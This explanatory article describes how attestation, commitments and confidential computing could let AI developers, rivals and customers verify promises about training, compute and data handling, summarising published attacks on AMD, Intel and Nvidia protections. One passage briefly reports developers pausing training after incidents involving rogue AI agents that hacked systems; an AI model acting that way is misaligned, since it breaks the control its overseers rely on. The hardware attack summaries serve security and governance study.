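# Verifiable compute and attestation: how AI developers and their customers can check each other's promises

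## What has to be checked, and between whom

Verifiable compute is computing that an outsider can check without just taking the operator's word. The outsider might check which program ran, what data it used, how large the job was, or whether the operator kept a copy of the data. The evidence can come from attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, or from cryptographic proofs, recordings of a data centre's work, physical sensors or audits. Chip and cloud companies built some of these tools for ordinary commercial security. Researchers now want to use them to check AI companies' promises about work done in data centres that few outsiders enter.

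Some of those promises depend on what competitors do. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI systems that could design their own successors, Anthropic wrote that it expects it would slow or temporarily pause development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Events that summer showed why verification matters. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI as pausing some model work while Anthropic, its main rival, maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused the training of unreleased models, for several weeks, after security incidents reported in late July. The dates suggest that both companies had paused some training at about the time the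 press reported that only OpenAI had. A rival relying on the news would probably have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had not paused, and Nolan's account of both pauses still rests on the companies' own statements.

Suppose a law firm pays for a particular model and sends it confidential contracts to summarise. The provider could pass the job to a smaller, cheaper model, and the summary might look much the same. It could also keep a copy of every contract, and nothing in the summary would show it. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that better tools could, among other things, let customers learn precisely which model they are dealing with and give them more confidence that nobody is copying their data.

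### The promises in each relationship

In both cases one party has promised to keep to a limit, and the other party cannot see whether it does. The promises differ in content and in who would want to check them.

| Promise | Who makes it | Who would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has stopped, or stays under an agreed size | Each developer | Rival developers, or an inspector they all accept |
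| A given set of chips runs finished models and trains none | Each developer | The same |
| Training follows agreed code and data | Each developer | The same |
| The model used for in-house AI research has passed agreed tests | Each developer | The same |
| The model named in the contract wrote the answer | The developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model | The customer |
| Nobody stores or reuses the customer's data | The developer or host | The customer |
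| The customer keeps to the rules of use | The customer | The developer |

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, is the source for the promises about chips, training code and in-house models. Amodo builds checking equipment, so it has a stake in the matter, but it also says it needs governments and AI companies to tell it which claims matter most. Some tools can check several kinds of promise and others only one.

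The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a promise of this kind. The promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can argue convincingly that it has contained those risks. Anthropic would then match or exceed the competitors' safety measures, and delay its own development until it could. Anthropic adds that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether the condition holds and will have to use its judgment.

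Who should do the checking between rivals is an open question. Developers could inspect each other directly, but competition law may get in the way. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, expects a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust issues, among others. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for checking. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed principles for legislation that include evaluators with employee-like access inside the companies. A customer has fewer choices and can either check the evidence itself or rely on an auditor who has seen more than it has.

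### Provers, verifiers and commitments

In the arms control literature, the prover is the party whose conduct is in question and who supplies the evidence, and the verifier is the party who checks it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that some agreements put each party in both roles. For example, if two developers agree to cap their training, each has to convince the other that it is complying.

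A developer could settle most questions by handing over everything, but none will, because its business depends on keeping its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and methods secret. The verifier may have secrets too. Harack notes that a test for knowledge of biological weapons can contain such knowledge, and a prover who has seen the test can train a model to pass it while defeating its purpose.

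A commitment deals with part of this problem. It is a short fingerprint that fixes a piece of data at a given time without revealing it, and it is usually made with a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the H changes the string throughout, and it then begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the input, or to find two inputs that give the same string.

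Suppose a developer hashes the log of a training run on Monday and gives the resulting 64 characters to a rival. The rival learns nothing about the run from them. If a dispute arises in March, the developer shows the log to an inspector, who hashes it again and compares the results. If anyone has changed even one digit since the first hash, the two will not match. When the hidden data are easy to guess, such as a yes or a no, the rival could hash every possibility and see which one matches, so the developer adds a long random number before hashing and keeps it secret until disclosure.

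The commitment does not guarantee that the log is true, because a developer can hash a forged log and later produce the same forgery. Harack and colleagues therefore want the hardware that does the work, or equipment on the network around it, to generate the commitments, and they want both sides to inspect that hardware. A zero-knowledge proof can let the prover show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. But it also needs some link between the hidden data and what the machines actually did.

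### Training, inference and the size of a run

Most promises between developers concern training, which changes a model's weights. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, and it is what a customer pays for. Developers measure both in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on real numbers, and for language models there is a handy estimate of the training total:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (for this purpose, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the chips multiply each parameter by some value and add the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes roughly 4 more. Inference needs only the first 2, so it takes about 2N operations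 for each token.

A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. At a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one chip would need about 17,000 days for this, and a thousand chips would need about 17 days. A cap on C is a bound, a limit that the parties can state without revealing what the computation contains. It is useful to a verifier because C can be estimated from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, independently of the estimate from the size of the model and its data. If the two estimates differ widely, something is missing from the account.

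The estimate is rough because it leaves out failed experiments and the extra computation that very long texts require. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N has to be the number in use. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, is a bigger problem because much of the work is producing trial answers, which is technically inference, and the weights change only afterwards. One model's answers can also become another model's training data. A promise that certain chips "only do inference" may therefore be true even if the chips help to train a model elsewhere.

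### Declared and undeclared work

Suppose two developers agree to keep every training run below 10²⁵ FLOP. One declares 100,000 chips, of which 80,000 answer customers' questions and 20,000 work on small training runs. The other developer has to check whether this description is accurate, especially whether the 80,000 chips are serving customers, and whether there are any undeclared chips. At the speed used above, 20,000 chips in an undeclared building would pass the cap in about 15 days, and even a careful inspection of the declared 100,000 would not reveal it.

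Every scheme has to handle both tasks, and they require different evidence. For a declared workload, which is computation the prover has reported, the prover can supply logs and commitments, let the verifier attach instruments, and repeat part of the work on request. For undeclared work, there is no record to start from, and the prover has to show that no such work exists. Here Harack and colleagues rely largely on methods that need no cooperation, such as satellite images, estimates of a country's chips and power supply, and intelligence work.

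The smaller a hidden site can be, the harder that search is. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread one large training run over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would make small sites matter as well as big ones. A developer might also rent capacity in another jurisdiction, a loophole that the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos.

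The law firm faces the same two tasks on a smaller scale. Evidence that a particular machine ran the right model and kept no data covers only declared work. Even if that evidence is flawless, the provider could have broken its promise by using software that copied the contracts on their way to the machine.

### How likely detection has to be

No method will catch every broken promise, but a method can deter developers from breaking promises without catching every case. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all developers slow down, but any developer that slows down alone risks losing. Inspection changes the payoffs because a developer that secretly breaks an agreement to slow down risks being caught.

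Let a developer who cheats gain G if nobody notices and lose L if somebody does, and count honest behaviour as zero. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. This falls below zero once

p > G / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%, so a verifier can miss nearly four violations out of five and still leave cheaters worse off on average. Several inspections can reach the threshold together. Five independent checks that each have a 5% chance of catching a violation have a combined chance of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A smaller penalty raises the threshold quickly, to 50% when L = 1.

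The most doubtful assumption in this very simple model is that a cheat who is caught forfeits the gain. A developer caught after finishing a forbidden training run still has the trained AI model. Suppose it keeps G whether or not it is caught, and detection only adds the loss L. Cheating is then worth G − pL, and the threshold detection rate rises to G/L, which is 25% with the same numbers. The difference matters more when the gain is larger. If a secret run yields a lasting lead worth 10 and the penalty is still 4, the threshold is 71% under the original formula, while in the revised version even certain detection fails to deter. Anthropic has a similar worry, that whoever carries on while others pause could inherit the lead. Against a gain of that kind, detection has to come early enough to stop the run, because a correct verdict six months later would do little good.

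If an honest developer has a 5% chance of being wrongly accused and suffering L, the 20% threshold rises to 24%, because honesty now carries an expected loss too. The model also assumes that somebody will impose the penalty. It leaves out the fear that the other side is already cheating, which may drive a developer to race however likely it is to be caught.

Between developers and customers, the simple version suits some promises better than others. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model saves a little on each answer but risks losing the contract, and a refund can undo most of the harm. The harm is harder to undo when a customer's document is copied, because the customer has no sure way of getting every copy back.

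### How compute became the thing to check

Amodo dates the field to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a paper that appeared in 2020, a month before OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In it, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and many colleagues from companies, universities and think tanks argued that statements of principle were not enough, and that developers should make claims specific enough for outsiders to check and hold them to. They sorted the means of doing this into institutions, such as audits, software, such as audit trails, and hardware. For hardware, they proposed security features for AI chips and much more precise accounting of the computing power a project uses.

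Most proposals for agreements between rivals came to focus on hardware, partly because there were few alternatives. Inspecting a model and certifying its properties would be more direct, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to another party. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace. According to the board, compute is necessary for frontier AI, and the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Compute occupies large buildings, it can be counted, and its owner can deny others access to it. Production is also concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

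Even so, compute does not measure danger. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve fast, so that the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year and a fixed cap limits capability less over time. They also warn that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, which complicates any count. Experts disagree widely about whether checks built into the hardware could work between states. The estimates the board collected ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

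## How a chip attests to the software it runs

Attestation is already in commercial use, unlike much of the hardware in proposals for international agreements. It grew out of a problem in cloud computing, where the company that owns a server can normally read everything on it. A customer rents a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares a server with others. A program called the hypervisor runs all the virtual machines on that server, and whoever controls it can copy a customer's memory or change the software while it runs. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) that background checks and access audits do not remove that power.

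A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that isolates the customer's software and data from the machine's operator, mainly by encrypting memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. AMD's version for servers is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX, and both protect a whole virtual machine. But a customer who cannot see the server cannot tell whether the protection is on, so the operator could run the job without it and claim otherwise.

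Remote attestation is meant to let someone far away verify what software a processor is running by checking a statement the processor has signed. The steps below follow AMD's design. Intel's differs mainly in its names and firmware details, according to Asad and colleagues.

### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

AMD burns a secret into each server processor at the factory, in fuses that no software is supposed to be able to read. A small security processor on the same chip derives a signing key from this secret and the version numbers of its firmware, the low-level software that AMD supplies. Each chip therefore has its own key, which changes when the firmware changes. Someone who steals the key for an old, flawed version cannot use it to work out the key for the repaired version.

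When the hypervisor starts a protected virtual machine, it loads the first software into memory one page (a small block of fixed size) at a time. The security processor hashes each page and adds it to a running digest:

d_new = SHA-384(d_old, SHA-384(page), address, type, permissions)

SHA-384 belongs to the same family as SHA-256 but produces a longer digest, of 48 bytes. Each digest is part of the input to the next, so the final one changes if anyone alters one byte, loads the pages in a different order or puts them at different addresses. This final digest is the launch measurement. It typically covers the virtual machine's firmware, the core of its operating system, a first set of files, the start-up settings and the initial state of the processor.

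Next, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. Software inside the virtual machine passes the nonce to the security processor in a 64-byte field that can hold any data. The security processor puts the field into a report of about a kilobyte, along with the launch measurement, the firmware versions and some flags about the machine, and signs the report. Without the nonce, an operator could keep a good report from Monday, change the software, and present the same report on Friday.

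### Checking one report

Suppose the law firm's provider runs its model inside a protected virtual machine. Before sending a contract, the firm asks for a report and checks it with its own software.

The firm first checks whose key signed the report. Its software reads the chip's identity and firmware version from the report and uses them to download the chip's certificate from AMD. AMD signs that certificate with a key for the processor family, and signs the family key's certificate with its root key. The firm keeps its own copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a fake root with a matching fake chain. It also checks AMD's list of revoked certificates. It then verifies the report's signature, which covers the first 672 bytes, and any change to those bytes makes the check fail.

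At this point the firm knows only that a genuine AMD chip signed the report. It still has to compare the contents with what it expects.

| Part of the report | What the firm expects | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | The published digest of the approved software | Different software, or the same software loaded differently |
| The 64 free bytes | A hash of the firm's nonce and the virtual machine's public encryption key | An old report, or one from a different connection |
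| Debug flag | Off | The operator can look inside |
| Firmware version | At least the firm's chosen minimum | Known security holes |
| Platform flags | Required protections active | Exposure to some known attacks |

The firm sends the contract only if everything matches, and encrypts it so that only software holding the matching private key, inside the virtual machine, can read it. A model developer that rents servers can protect its weights the same way, by storing them encrypted and releasing the key only to a machine that passes. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, treats acting on the verifier's results as essential, because results that nobody looks at add nothing to security.

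The firm also needs a trustworthy reference value, which is the expected digest, calculated in advance. An auditor can reproduce it from the source code only if the build produces exactly the same files, and even a time stamp that the build software inserts would change the digest. The Trusted Computing Group suggests publishing the finished programs and recording them in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. This makes it hard for an operator to deploy a malicious version secretly, though it does not guarantee that anyone reads the code.

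Tying the report to the connection is harder than it looks in the table. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on seven ways of doing this. None prevented an attack in which the client verifies a genuine server but ends up encrypting its data to a compromised one. The problem affected working systems, including the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. The law firm could therefore send its contract to a compromised server even if every check on the report succeeded.

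### GPUs, racks and the cost of protection

AI models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, and a TEE in the main processor does not by itself protect the data sent to them. Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protection to the GPU, which starts in a confidential mode and produces its own signed report on its firmware and configuration, again with a nonce. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the verifier compares the report's measurements with known good values, much as it does for the main processor.

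The processor's attestation has to be linked to the GPU's. In the design of *PAL*M* (2026), which pairs an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100, the virtual machine must obtain valid evidence from the GPU before relying on it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the arrangement on the later B200. A remote customer checks Intel's and Nvidia's reports together, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the evidence passes. Encryption then covers the link between processor and GPU, as well as NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

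Nvidia's newest platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing across a whole rack of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink connections among them. VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale platform to do so, and Nvidia lists its chips as in full production. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill almost 1,400 such racks. To check a training run that spans them, a verifier would also have to establish that the racks' attestation reports belong to the same job and that traffic between racks is separately protected.

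To measure how much confidential computing slows AI models, Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off. With well-configured software, inference slowed by less than 1% on one GPU, about 1.5% on four and about 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13%. Inference slowed by 30 to 40% when standard software had unsuitable settings, which may explain why confidential computing is sometimes thought to be slow.

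The slowdown comes almost entirely from communication to and between GPUs, rather than from their arithmetic. The main processor directs a GPU through many small commands, and encryption increases the time to send each one from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test with 181 commands for each step of text generation, the protection made a step take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded all the commands in advance and submitted them as one bundle, the step took only 4% longer. Training also slows down because the GPUs constantly exchange results and have to encrypt that traffic, and bundling commands cannot remove this delay.

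If training slowed by the same proportion in a large cluster, the thousand-chip run in the earlier example would take about 19 days instead of 17. That is a guess, because Asad and Grunseid tested nothing larger than a single server, and they expect traffic between servers to be harder to protect without slowing training. They work for Confidential.ai, which develops attestation software, and their tests assumed that the hardware was secure.

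### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that a genuine chip with specific firmware loaded a specific set of bytes into a protected virtual machine, and that the software in that machine supplied the report's 64 free bytes. This holds only if the chip's key is still secret and its firmware works properly.

The attestation report does not show that the software is harmless. If the approved program contains a line that copies every contract to a disk, the measurement will still match. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes the same distinction for a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. Attestation could show an applicant that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules on the original application. Audits and human reviewers would have to judge whether the score was fair.

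The launch measurement also leaves out files that the virtual machine loads from disk after launch, which usually include a large model's weights. To cover the weights, the measured software has to hash them as it loads them and put the result in the 64 free bytes. The customer can then use the chip's report to check the loading program, and use the hash from that program to check the weights. If someone breaks into the virtual machine after a report is issued, that report remains valid and doesn't show the break-in.

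To check a promise about training, a verifier would want to know how much work the chips did, which attestation does not measure. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that a privileged operator can reset or forge its counters. The attested program could count its own operations, but then somebody has to audit the counting code.

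A report also covers only the machine that produced it, so it cannot rule out undeclared chips elsewhere. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation does not establish where a GPU is. Reports can even fail to show how many declared chips there are. AMD offers cloud companies an alternative signing key whose certificate omits the chip's identity, because some of them do not want outsiders to fingerprint their machines. This matters little to the law firm, but a rival that received a thousand such reports could not tell whether they came from a thousand chips or one. An agreement between developers would therefore have to require reports that identify the chip.

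Finally, the procedure assumes that the chip maker is honest and competent. Engineers call everything that must work as claimed the trusted computing base. Here it includes the processor and its firmware, the vendor's handling of its root keys, the GPU with its own firmware and keys, the cryptography, and the software in the virtual machine. That is much less than an ordinary cloud customer has to trust, but Asad and colleagues describe it as concentrated trust in one company. Attaching an Nvidia GPU adds a second company. Cloud companies increasingly design their own chips, and an AI developer that did so would be issuing the certificates for its own evidence, so a rival would have little reason to accept them.

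### Attacks that work through software

The chipmaker's competence is as much of a worry as its honesty. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys from AMD's older Milan server processors, using only software. With that secret, an attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaw, which defeats the purpose of changing the key with each update. A patch has closed the first step of the attack, but it doesn't protect chips whose secrets have already leaked.

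*Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP. A malicious operator can leave critical memory protections unset while the machine still passes its start-up checks. The operator can then read or change a customer's memory and forge valid reports. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) also covers Skyfall, a second attack that exposes data in the same AMD environments.

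The vendors do promise to prevent attacks like these. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand a hostile hypervisor, so a flaw that lets the hypervisor in counts as a defect, and firmware updates can sometimes fix it.

### Attacks by someone who can open the server

AMD and Intel do not promise protection against physical attacks. These TEEs treat the processor as safe and the memory modules outside it as unsafe, so data is encrypted as it travels over the wires between them. Since 2025, several research teams have attacked that connection with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the machine.

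The first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, appeared in the autumn of 2025 and worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap read the encrypted traffic and inferred secrets from it. Battering RAM interfered with the memory, using a device that cost about $50. SecurityWeek reported that its inventors suggested rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians or police might be able to use such a device, or that someone might tamper with memory modules before delivery.

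The TEE.fail attack followed in October 2025 and extended the threat to DDR5, the memory in current servers. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost less than $1,000, and in some cases the researchers obtained secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes for an attacker who also controls the operating system.

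Anyone who steals an attestation key can sign a report about software that never ran. The TEE.fail team used stolen keys to get past Nvidia's attestation as well, while running AI workloads with no protection. They did not have to break the GPU. The team explained to SecurityWeek that the GPU's protection depends on the virtual machine on the main processor, so an attack on that virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

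*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that uses parts costing $159 to make the processor accept old data as new. It works because Intel's and AMD's designs encrypt large amounts of memory but do not check that the data are current. On Intel TDX, the team gave a virtual machine they controlled the launch measurement of a trusted one, and the processor signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The Hacker News (*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026) called it the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks had only read data.

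In response to TEE.fail, Intel (2025) reiterated that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. That is consistent with AMD's published design, which relies on whoever houses the server not to attack it physically.

AMD guards against some physical tampering. After BadRAM, an attack that preceded WireTap and Battering RAM, it added a firmware check for one kind of memory tampering at startup. The attestation report includes the result, but Shen and Qin note that a cheap DDR4 device got around the check. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reported new protection built into the silicon, apparently for AMD's Versal line of reprogrammable chips and not its server processors. A complete fix would probably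 require new hardware. According to TechRadar, the researchers behind the DDR4 attacks traced the weakness to a deliberate choice that favoured scale over freshness and integrity.

### When the operator owns the machine

The law firm may be able to tolerate leaving physical attacks out of scope, because a large cloud company that opened its own servers to steal one client's contracts would be risking its whole business for very little. But the firm still has to trust the company with physical access to the servers, even though AMD's design treats the same company's hypervisor as untrusted.

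That assumption fails between rival developers. A developer that wants to hide a training run may own the servers and employ the technicians, and it can take as long as it likes. The $159 is negligible to a developer that can afford 100,000 GPUs. If the hidden run gives it a lasting lead, the developer also gains far more than a dishonest cloud technician would.

One remedy is to have the machine hosted by a neutral third party with no reason to attack either side. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes a way to certify properties of private software, recommends this and suggests cloud companies as hosts because they tightly control access to their data centres. This seems sensible for a single audit, but it is harder to arrange for a developer's whole computing fleet. Several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models or have invested in companies that do, so they may not be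 neutral.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, in which an attacker with one compromised server at home can forge reports and pretend that the work is running in a reputable company's data centre. If the company endorses the machines it controls, a verifier can reject reports from all others. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners identify their machines by the certificates they hold. This protects an honest company's customers from outsiders, but it doesn't help when the company that endorses the machines is the one under suspicion.

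The remaining defenses are guards, cameras and seals. They would have to protect a server throughout its life, because De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering in transit and government-compelled access as threats alongside the rogue technician. An inspector needs to know whether anyone has ever opened the case. Occasional checks inside the server are not enough, because a stolen key keeps working after the thief removes the device used to steal it.

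A rough calculation suggests that seals could still help a great deal. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers of eight, and the verifier has a list of every chip's identity. To pass off 20,000 GPUs as doing permitted work, the developer would need false reports from 2,500 servers, and each stolen key works for only one server. At three minutes a server, the physical work would take only 125 hours, but it would break a fifth of the seals. An inspector who examined ten servers at random would have a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of missing every broken seal. With twenty servers, the chance falls to about 1%. The calculation assumes that the developer can't replace a seal convincingly and doesn't know in advance which servers the inspector will choose. It also assumes that an attack on attestation requires physical access to each server, and a newly discovered software flaw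 could suddenly make that false.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) proposes a similar standard. Ansari argues that hardware for checking agreements should be tamper-evident, like the equipment of nuclear inspectors, because nobody can make it tamper-proof against a state. AI chips may be some way from meeting even this standard. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the open problems. Others would rather have both sides inspect separate checking equipment than rely on the prover's chips.

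### If the signatures fail

Every step from the chip to the vendor's root certificate depends on digital signatures. AMD's attestation reports use a scheme called ECDSA P-384. Its private key is a secret number k, and its public key is a point Q on a particular curve:

Q = kG

G is a fixed, public starting point, and kG means adding G to itself k times under a special rule of addition. A computer can calculate Q from k almost instantly. With the best published methods, an ordinary computer would need roughly 2¹⁹² steps to calculate k from Q, which is far more than is feasible. A large enough quantum computer could do it quickly, so governments and companies have been preparing to move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics.

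That move became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that tests of unreleased models at both companies had independently turned up flaws in some of the encryption and signature methods used online. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and not in how programmers implemented it. The statement named no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They wrote that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

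Nobody outside the small group with access to the findings can therefore say whether they affect the signatures in attestation. If they did, the consequences would be worse than those of any interposer. Anyone who could calculate a chip's private key from the public key in its certificate could forge that chip's reports without physical access to the server. Anyone who could calculate the private key behind the vendor's root certificate could certify chips that do not exist. Old reports would also lose much of their value as evidence, unless the verifier could show that it had received them before forgery became possible.

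Replacing the signatures would require an update to the verifier's software, and the chip maker would also have to supply firmware that signs in the new way and issue new certificates. Older processors might not be able to make the change safely. The new scheme might not last either. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack put no production system at risk, but a chip maker that fixes one signature scheme in silicon now has good reason to leave room for a second.

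## What customers can verify about privacy

A model needs readable text to summarise a contract, so an AI service can't use the end-to-end encryption of messaging apps, where the company in the middle has no key to the data it passes along. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on confidential AI services, points out that without special protection, whoever runs the servers can read every prompt. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* notes that researchers generally can't verify a cloud service's claim that it doesn't log certain data. An engineer fixing a fault might also log thousands of requests by accident.

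Some cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but so far they work only for small jobs such as producing a digital signature. Running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the security firm NCC Group's review of a Google system. Companies have therefore settled for attested private inference, in which a prompt becomes readable only inside machines that have attested to the software they are running.

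### One request, from phone to deletion

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Suppose a partner at the law firm asks her phone to summarise a contract.

The phone has to show that it is entitled to use the service without revealing whose phone it is. Apple uses blind signatures for this. In the basic version, the signing server has a public key (N, e) and a private number d. The phone makes up a random number m as a ticket and a second one, r, as a disguise. It then sends

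x = m · rᵉ mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. The server raises x to the power d. The key's designer picks e and d so that this turns rᵉ back into r, which makes the result mᵈ · r. The phone divides out r and keeps mᵈ, the server's signature on a ticket that the server never saw. Anyone can later confirm that the signature is genuine by raising it to the power e, which gives m, but the server can't tell which phone it signed the ticket for.

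The request then travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. Apple's load balancer, which assigns work to servers, receives the ticket and a little information about which model the phone needs, and returns a set of servers that are likely to be free. The phone checks each server's certificate and attested measurement, and encrypts the key that decrypts the request only for servers that pass. Neither the relay nor the load balancer can decrypt the request.

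One of those servers decrypts the contract, runs the model and returns the summary. Its software then deletes the request's data and periodically recycles its memory in case anything was left behind. At every reboot, the server's security chip generates a new random key for the disk and discards the old one, so any data left on the disk becomes unreadable. Apple also left out remote login and general-purpose logging, which engineers normally rely on when a service breaks. Their absence is probably a bigger drawback than the slight slowdown from encryption.

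Encrypting for only some of the servers limits the damage from a break-in. Suppose there are 10,000 servers and each phone encrypts for 50 of them. An attacker who controls one server could decrypt at most 0.5% of requests. For an even chance of decrypting one particular request, the attacker would need k servers, where

1 − (1 − k/10,000)⁵⁰ = 0.5

which gives a k of about 138. The attacker can't easily steer the partner's request towards a compromised server, because the load balancer doesn't know whose request it is.

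AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks from their promises, but Apple plans for them. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacture, then seals the case and activates a tamper switch. The servers are checked when they reach the data centre, and an outside observer monitors those checks.

### What a public log adds

Attestation alone would not stop Apple from writing a special version of the software for one user and attesting to that version. Apple's phones accept only software measurements that appear in a public log, and Apple cannot remove an entry from that log undetected. To spy on that user, Apple would have to list the malicious version where any researcher could see it.

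Logs like this commonly use a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash is left. That last hash is a commitment to the whole log. To prove an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one hash for each level of the tree, or about log₂ n hashes for n entries. For a million entries that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, so a phone can check the proof almost instantly.

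The log entry is only a fingerprint of the software. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days or when the relevant update is available, whichever is sooner. A phone may therefore trust a version for weeks before any outsider can examine it. The log makes it likely that cheating will eventually be discovered, which should deter a company that cares about its reputation.

### Apple, Google, Meta and Anthropic compared

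| Design | What the user's device relies on | What the maker publishes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute | A match between the server's measurement and a public log | All production software, some source code, research tools | In use |
| Google, Private AI Compute (as of November 2025) | A key that Google's internal systems let only approved software use | Fingerprints of the server programs | In use |
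| Meta, Private Processing | A match between the server's measurement and a log held by another company | Log entries for the server software, two audit reports | In use in WhatsApp |
| Anthropic and Pattern Labs, confidential inference | The server's attestation | A design report | Design |

Apple's system is the easiest of these for an outsider to examine. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by a security firm, called the design exceptional, though not flawless. Apple supplies a tool that runs the server software on an ordinary Mac, and a researcher used it to find a serious flaw in the code that prepares a server for work. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the flaw undermined the system's privacy guarantees and earned the researcher $150,000. Publishing the software therefore worked as intended, but before the flaw was found, affected servers could have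 passed attestation because they were running exactly the software Apple had approved.

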